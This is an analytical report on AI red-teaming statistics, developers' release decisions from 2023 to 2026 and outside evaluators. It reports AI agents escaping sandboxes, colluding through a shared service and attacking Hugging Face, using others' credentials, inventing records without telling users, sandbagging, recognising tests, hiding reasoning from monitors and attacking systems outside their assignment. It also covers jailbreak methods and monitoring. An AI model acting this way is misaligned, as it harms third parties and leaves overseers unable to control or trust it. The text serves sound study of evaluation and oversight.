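All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with real users. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some models had recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Anthropic is also concerned about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A model could do this on a person's instructions or unprompted, for example to improve its chances of release.

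In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. These models had high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. OpenAI's experiments suggest that a model's guess about the purpose of the test partly explains the difference. For instance, a model might take a warning in an obviously artificial task as part of a puzzle.

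Test scores can therefore be too high or too low. They can still help compare models, since OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use, but this is not enough to determine how often a model will misbehave after release.

Developers try to make tests harder for models to recognise, but a newer model may recognise a scenario that an older one did not. OpenAI sometimes removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. For tasks that require software tools, another model has to imitate the tools' responses, and a mistake can reveal that the task is a test.

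### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the organisers should check that the attempts tested the safeguard before drawing any conclusion. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) describes an agent whose software checked every request to change a file or setting. The researchers showed the agent six web pages containing hostile instructions, and no forbidden change occurred in three runs. But the agent never requested one, so the check never operated and the result was not evidence that it worked.

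An automated attacker can also refuse to attack. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a language model plays a manipulative user, and its provider's safety filter sometimes blocks it. The researchers exclude those conversations. If 20 out of 100 planned attacks never took place and 16 of the other 80 succeeded, the success rate should be 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent. Counting the missing attacks as failures would lower the rate to 16 per cent and make the target look safer than the completed attacks showed.

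Now suppose that all 300 attempts were genuine and independent, and that each had the same chance *p* of success. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 300, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 per cent. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time would therefore pass the whole test about once in 20 tries. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a clean result rules out only rates higher than that. To find the limit for any number of attempts, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is close to

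*p* = 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest rate that is plausible based on the result, and the true rate may be much lower.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same mathematics to eight public sets of test prompts. Seven are large enough to rule out a 1 per cent failure rate if the model withstands every prompt. None can rule out a 0.1 per cent rate, because that takes about 3,000 prompts and the largest set has 2,100. The table includes this set and AdvBench, which has 520 prompts.

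| Attempts, with no successes | Highest plausible rate | Chance that a model with a 0.1% rate gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

Developers do not always publish enough information for this calculation. A reported rate of 0 per cent could mean none out of 10 or, after rounding, 4 out of 1,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that developers also count different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. The tests in a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the difficulty, and none of these three counts can be used directly as *n*.

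### A small chance over many attempts

A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, and a model with that rate would probably pass a test of 300 attempts. An attacker may make many more. With the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 attempts the chance is 95 per cent. At the 0.05 per cent rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's direct injections, the chance would be about 39 per cent after 1,000 attempts.

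How much this matters depends on the harm. One rude reply in 1,000 may be tolerable, but one set of working instructions for a weapon may be all an attacker needs. Developers can make repeated attempts harder by limiting messages or suspending accounts.

### Why adaptive attackers break the calculation

Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent of one another. An attacker who learns from refusals breaks both assumptions. If the chance of success starts at 0.1 per cent and rises steadily to 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

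Attempts can also depend on one another because they use the same idea. If one idea in 1,000 always works on a certain model and the rest never do, somebody who picks an idea at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of success. Repeating that idea 1,000 times does not improve the odds, while picking at random again each time raises them to 63 per cent. An attacker who can tell from a refusal that a group of similar ideas will fail may need far fewer attempts.

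The same problem weakens a clean test result. Suppose the red team's 300 attempts were ten versions each of 30 ideas, and all versions of an idea nearly always succeed or fail together. The team has then run closer to 30 independent trials than 300, and by the rule of three, a failure rate of about 10 per cent is still plausible.

The difficulty remains when safeguards are combined. Suppose that a product fails only if both the model's training and a separate filter fail, and that each has passed 300 tests of its own, which puts the limit on each one's failure rate at 1 per cent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a method that combines these results without assuming that the two fail independently. It adds the tests together, which gives a limit of 3 divided by 600, or 0.5 per cent. Multiplying the two limits would give 0.01 per cent, a fiftieth of that, but would require independent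 failures. A disguised request may get past both safeguards for the same reason.

Finally, the rule of three applies only to attacks chosen in the same way as those in the test, and a real attacker can choose others. In the 2026 experiment on instructions, for example, the attacking model's prompts failed when the researchers sent them to the targets unrevised. The targets would have looked very safe if the test had ended there. After the attacker adapted the same prompts to each target's replies, 16 to 18 per cent of them worked.

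OpenAI now gives "auditor" agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave, and the auditors change the task after seeing each response. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. As with CART, this search can show that a serious failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

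## How results delay, limit or stop a release, 2023 to 2026

None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024 led a company to withhold a model. Since then, developers have delayed models and restricted some abilities to selected users, and OpenAI shelved a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Red teaming supplied only part of the evidence for these decisions. Developers also relied heavily on capability tests and on incidents in which a model under development had already caused harm.

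### How a finding reaches the people who decide

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, nine months after it released GPT-4, and has revised it since. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. Under its own rules, OpenAI must have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model that reaches the High threshold before deploying it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

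In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. Both conditions concern ability, so a model could be Critical even if it refused every request from the public.

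OpenAI therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards, which it measures mainly with benchmarks and expert assessments. It also needs to know whether an attacker could get past the safeguards and use those capabilities. Red teaming mostly helps answer this second question.

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but it can't block a release itself. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The leadership therefore runs the business and also makes the final judgment about whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized".

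The thresholds cover only the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Finding that a model invents court cases would not normally trigger one, and staff would fix the problem and retest the model as usual. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for both.

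Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has also let the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

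According to Kumari, Google DeepMind combines automated tests with manual red teaming by specialist teams. Its documents on Gemini models report content safety separately from advanced capabilities. Kumari notes that all three companies still do much of their testing in-house.

### A test that caused harm

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, the agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

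OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they used a shared internal service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored their work.

The shared service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security response the next day. The attack on Hugging Face still took place, from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's August technical report says the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

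To find out what a model can do, testers need a version that does not refuse, along with tools and a demanding task. That version can also do the most damage if the test environment fails. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that, judging from later tests, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. This is some reassurance about those products, but their safeguards did not protect Hugging Face. A safety review held only before release would not have protected it either, because nobody planned to release the model.

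The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing those risks.

### Pausing training to rebuild the test environment

After the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

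During the pause, engineers attacked and strengthened the research environments. They put model-written code into stronger sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach. They removed shared services that might be vulnerable and arranged the network so that breaking into one service would not be enough to reach the internet.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before July, it mainly monitored models that employees were using and its most advanced training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them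 to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

### The evidence that made Astra Critical

OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model for general release, while it made these changes. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Because of this uncertainty, it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

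Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test as well. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

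In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Although these assessments resemble red teaming, they measured Astra's ability to attack rather than its resistance to misuse, because the targets were the browser and operating system. OpenAI had also given Astra fewer restrictions for these published tests than an ordinary user would meet.

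### Retraining a model before release

GPT-4 is an early documented case of a model released after retraining. An expert had got an earlier version to answer chemical requests, and OpenAI trained the launch version to refuse them. For Astra, OpenAI again used new training methods to make the model refuse harmful requests more reliably. It also changed how it graded the model during reinforcement learning so that Astra would respect security restrictions.

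OpenAI and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which it published at launch, compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with cyberattacks | Refused 59% | Refused 91.5% | Test of resistance to hostile users |
| Very hard hacking tasks, with a chance to cheat by attacking nearby systems | Tried to cheat in 56% of tests | Never tried | Test based on the July incident |
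| Response when an automatic reviewer blocks an action | Less likely to respect the block | Never tried to get round it | Test of obedience to restrictions |
| More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from inside OpenAI | About twice as many serious warnings | About half as many as Sol | Simulation of employees' use |

Only the first row measures resistance to an attacker, while the others measure whether the model breaks rules when no user is trying to make it. The two models also differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from safety training.

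Astra still failed to refuse 8.5 per cent of the jailbreaks. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, but they explain why OpenAI did not rely on retraining alone.

### Adding safeguards around the model

The link between a red-team finding and a new safeguard is clearer in the release of GPT-5.6. Automated red teaming found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on many requests, and OpenAI then improved the system around the model to catch more of them. OpenAI also added classifiers that look for signs of cyberattacks in the model's internal activity.

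For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at detecting misuse spread over several conversations, and made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company judged to be high risk. It reran old jailbreaks to check that they no longer worked, and used its latest attacker models to look for new ones. That search was still under way on 1 September, two days before the launch. The launch summary reports that OpenAI ran the tests, but not how many new jailbreaks they found or what the company changed in response.

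OpenAI also introduced monitoring for customers similar to what it had built for its own staff. Whenever Astra uses a tool, classifiers check its reasoning and actions and can stop the task. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action first, but tasks running through the API stop without that option.

OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes avoided detection during sabotage tasks.

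OpenAI released Astra anyway. It noted that testers had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions in its other tests. The second argument is weaker where those tests depend on monitors, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning might trigger fewer warnings without behaving better. The drop in warnings on the coding tasks may therefore overstate the improvement. The hacking tests are stronger evidence because an attempt to attack another system is visible in the model's actions.

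### Giving some abilities to selected users

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more people doing defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The main evidence for this limit came from tests of Astra's abilities. Red teaming of the safeguards helped OpenAI decide that the public could safely have the rest of the model.

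OpenAI acknowledged that the restriction would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix weaknesses, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The safeguards could also interrupt long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

Anthropic has made a similar division with two models, Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for selected users. In its June 2026 system card for the previous versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company reported this risk even though it judged that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create new chemical or biological weapons.

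A company can limit access to a model without giving up revenue. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also screens customers for GPT-6 Rosalind, a life sciences model, and charges three times as much for it as for its predecessor.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's new isolation. While working on a search task, it sent a question to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, longer than the half hour OpenAI had set in August for its most urgent alerts.

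OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. Later that September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

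Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had described staying within those limits as one of GPT-6 Astra's main improvements. Evidently, a model can lose a safety gain made in the previous one. The reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra does not include a failure rate or specify whether red teamers provoked its failures or they appeared during ordinary tasks, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was than the one OpenAI had released.

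The decision did not stop the whole GPT-6.1 series. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the company has also introduced GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's description of its methods for measuring alignment already refers to system cards for GPT-6.2.

### A review before each stage of use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's current process. A model must pass a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next of three stages. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, with oversight from the board committee.

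| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for everyday work | The model's training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's training, classifiers and investigations after use |

OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm during research, so it cuts these models off from the internet. It also regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolated environment, so red teaming now tests the environment as well as the chat model.

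Researchers can also stop a model through a system called Control Room, which ends its output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This would not have solved the whole problem in September, because Control Room acts only after it receives an instruction, and most of the delay came earlier, while people were investigating.

The risk increases when employees start using a model for everyday work, because it may then have access to the internet, internal messages and source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions and has it repeat recorded coding tasks. Internal use can still reveal new behavior, and OpenAI describes pausing it for one model that found ways around a scanner that checked its work. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so the problem was clear only from the whole sequence. The company rebuilt its safeguards to follow whole sequences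 of actions and turned the incidents into tests.

Before public release, OpenAI runs its automated attackers again and reviews any warnings from employees' use of the model. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. After release, investigators look for abuse spread across several accounts, which a classifier that processes one conversation at a time may miss.

### Towards safety cases

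OpenAI also wants to review training runs while they are in progress. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases.

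For example, a developer might claim that a model in training can't send anything to the internet. To support this, the developer could have partly trained versions of the same model attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach. It would also need to show that monitors would detect an escape and stop the run. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for this kind of testing and for records that nobody can alter. They also advise developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set a rate at which further work would be blocked.

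Failed attempts to break out of a sandbox during a test can't rule out a rare success, and a long training run may give a model far more opportunities to escape than the test did. The developer therefore also needs evidence about how the sandbox works, and safeguards to limit the damage if the sandbox fails.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. Its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not apply to decisions about internal use or public release.

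### Commercial pressure and accepted delays

By late 2026 there was good evidence that OpenAI, a leading developer, would accept some delay. It had twice paused major training, greatly expanded its monitoring and shelved a model it had planned to sell. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company expects its stronger evidence requirements to slow releases.

The delays were short, though. One of OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks and the other 11 days, and it released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. OpenAI had spent about six months on testing and safety work before releasing GPT-4, a far less capable model. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already been testing earlier models and building safeguards before Astra, but anyone examining the new evidence still had little time. The company promised the fullest account in a system card at launch,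 which was too late for outsiders to influence the decision to release.

OpenAI stopped training in August after its agents attacked another company, and again in September after an agent reached the internet. Both incidents were hard to ignore. Red teaming helped OpenAI repair and check the safeguards, but there is less evidence that a red-team result alone would make the company stop training.

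California has sued OpenAI over the issue. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strongest version of them. However, a company can accept short delays after an accident even if pressure to grow kept it from preventing the accident.

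OpenAI said in a November essay, described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. It proposed shared thresholds that no company could pass without showing that its safeguards were sufficient. These thresholds would reduce the advantage of moving first, an advantage that Anthropic's revised policy also takes into account, but only if the main competitors followed them.

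OpenAI prefers to base these thresholds on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If *L* is the model's average loss per token, its perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Because loss falls smoothly as developers add computing power, they could predict roughly when a model would reach a perplexity threshold and prepare its safeguards in time. But GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly while its loss fell smoothly. A dangerous ability could also improve suddenly before a model reached the next threshold, so developers would still need to test for such abilities directly. OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model, which had become harder between GPT-5.6 Sol and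 Astra.

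## Outside testers and their terms, 2023 to 2026

No law or public promise obliged OpenAI to bring in outside testers when it began testing GPT-4 in August 2022. Over the next four years, governments and researchers came to expect outside testing, and developers promised more of it. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the companies still chose the evaluators and largely decided what the evaluators could see.

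### The DEF CON contest and the July 2023 promises

In May 2023, several AI companies agreed to let the public attack their models that August at DEF CON, a yearly hacking conference in Las Vegas. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Hugging Face and DEFCON 31 (August 2023) on Red Teaming ChatGPT* lists Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The contest was part of a White House initiative, and an administration official called it the first public assessment of large language models. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, the group that hosted the contest, said that companies' red teams had worked largely in private and that the models' problems would remain until more people knew how to test them.

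On 21 July 2023, before the contest took place, the White House obtained broader commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders red team new models for misuse, harm to society and risks to national security, and to encourage outsiders to report flaws. The commitments were voluntary. The one on red teaming covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, such as GPT-4, so a company could keep it without retesting its existing chatbot.

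About 2,200 people took part in the DEF CON contest, according to its organisers, and held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and a choice of 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number hidden in its instructions. Judges accepted about 2,700 of the conversations (15.5 per cent) as successful attacks. This rate combines easy challenges with hard ones, so it is a poor measure of any particular model's safety. The contest did show that members of the public, with less than an hour each, could together find many failures.

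It is much harder to tell what the developers did with those failures, as with the other exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024.

### An executive order and its repeal

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told companies training the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the federal government. The order did not require companies to wait for approval before releasing a model, and they could use their own staff as testers. Majumdar and colleagues complained that the order limited AI red teaming to testing AI systems.

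President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test models, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers work with it by agreement.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty to red team. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce risks to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. A developer can use its own red team to meet the requirement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that the Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

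American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which also deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required outside evaluations or set a standard for how thorough they should be.

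On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged that their companies would monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and would have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, like the commitments of 2023, but broader in one respect, because outsiders would assess how each company manages risk in addition to attacking its models.

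### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had worked with both the British and American institutes and with private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. For its reasoning model o3, it gave outside assessors early checkpoints as well as final release candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, help plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

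The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and reported the results on 28 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the institute tested Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the victim relies on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

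OpenAI's own test of a similar weakness had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Sol often attacking nearby systems to cheat and Astra never trying. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the tasks were different and the institute counted completed attacks. A more capable model will complete more attacks even if it attempts no more of them. Still, OpenAI's figures alone would have suggested that Astra was much better at staying within its limits. The institute's test makes that doubtful, which shows why a second tester with different tasks is useful.

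The institute's report came out 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, but the institute had no power to delay the launch. Hashim objected to this arrangement in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, when OpenAI released an earlier model, GPT-5.5. He accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, but complained that OpenAI was "grading its own homework" and also making the final decision.

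### Too little time and too little control

Private evaluators also lack this power, and sometimes have very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release, but received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for such work, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

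Developers have also had a say in what evaluators publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. OpenAI gave METR useful access, which included a version of the model without the usual safeguards and a view of its raw reasoning. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text. Readers of either document can't tell what the developer asked METR to change.

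METR got better terms for a broader study earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. It thanked the four companies for more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. The study shows that competing developers can let the same outsiders examine them all, and those outsiders can then compare the companies or describe risks they share.

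### Clinicians who tested ChatGPT without OpenAI

Outsiders can also test a chat model through the public product, without any agreement. Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together a group of 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. The participants wrote 376 prompts based on real clinical situations and looked for answers that were unsafe, false or biased, or violated privacy. Six medically trained reviewers then rechecked the answers.

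Overall, 20.1 per cent of 1,504 responses were inappropriate. The rate varied by model:

| Model | Inappropriate responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o, which the researchers tested after the event | 20.4% |

Internet access did not reduce GPT-4's errors, and GPT-4o did no better than the older GPT-4. The two models differed by about 17 prompts out of 376, which could be due to chance. Newer models gave inappropriate responses in 21.5 per cent of the cases that GPT-3.5 had handled acceptably. A hospital that switches to a better model can therefore introduce errors its users have never seen, even if the new model makes fewer errors overall.

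These rates do not measure how often ChatGPT gives bad medical advice in everyday use, because the participants were trying to find failures. The study applied clinical knowledge to a subject that most general red teaming covers only briefly. Chang and colleagues turned the prompts into a benchmark that others can use on later models, much as OpenAI did with its own testers' findings. They did not need OpenAI to decide which answers counted as failures.

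### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Uninvited testers may break a company's rules by doing their work. To find out whether a chatbot will help with fraud, for example, a researcher has to ask it to. In 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their products in good faith. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that the signers described a "chilling effect", in which researchers avoid tests that might lead to a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts.

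01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reports that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into a model's weaknesses. Companies enforced these terms to different degrees, but researchers whose accounts were suspended had no formal way to appeal, and losing an account could also stop their other work. Only a fairly small group that the companies had chosen had clear legal permission to look for flaws.

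The signatories wanted a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test responsibly, and a direct way to report what they find. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance said that without one, researchers could only have an effect by embarrassing a company in public.

The companies' concern is reasonable, because a criminal's attempt to get past the safeguards looks the same as a researcher's. If anyone could avoid a ban by claiming to do research, account suspensions would be much less effective. A safe harbour would need some way to identify researchers, such as having them register projects in advance. But if the developer alone decided who could register, it could again choose its own critics.

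Even with full legal protection, uninvited testers could examine only the released product, not unfinished checkpoints, models that a company uses only internally, or records of how a model behaved in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran mostly on a research model that the public could not have tested.

### Why evaluators moved inside the companies

The investigation of that attack showed that outsiders could learn a lot from inside a company but could do little in a short visit. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit organisation spent two days at OpenAI at first, and six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident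 or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who have continuing access inside a developer, beyond testing a model just before release. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work.

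OpenAI then published the four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

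| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, test records and monitoring records from that run |
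| Transluce, at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic's models, including by red teaming them | Like an employee's, with details undecided in September |

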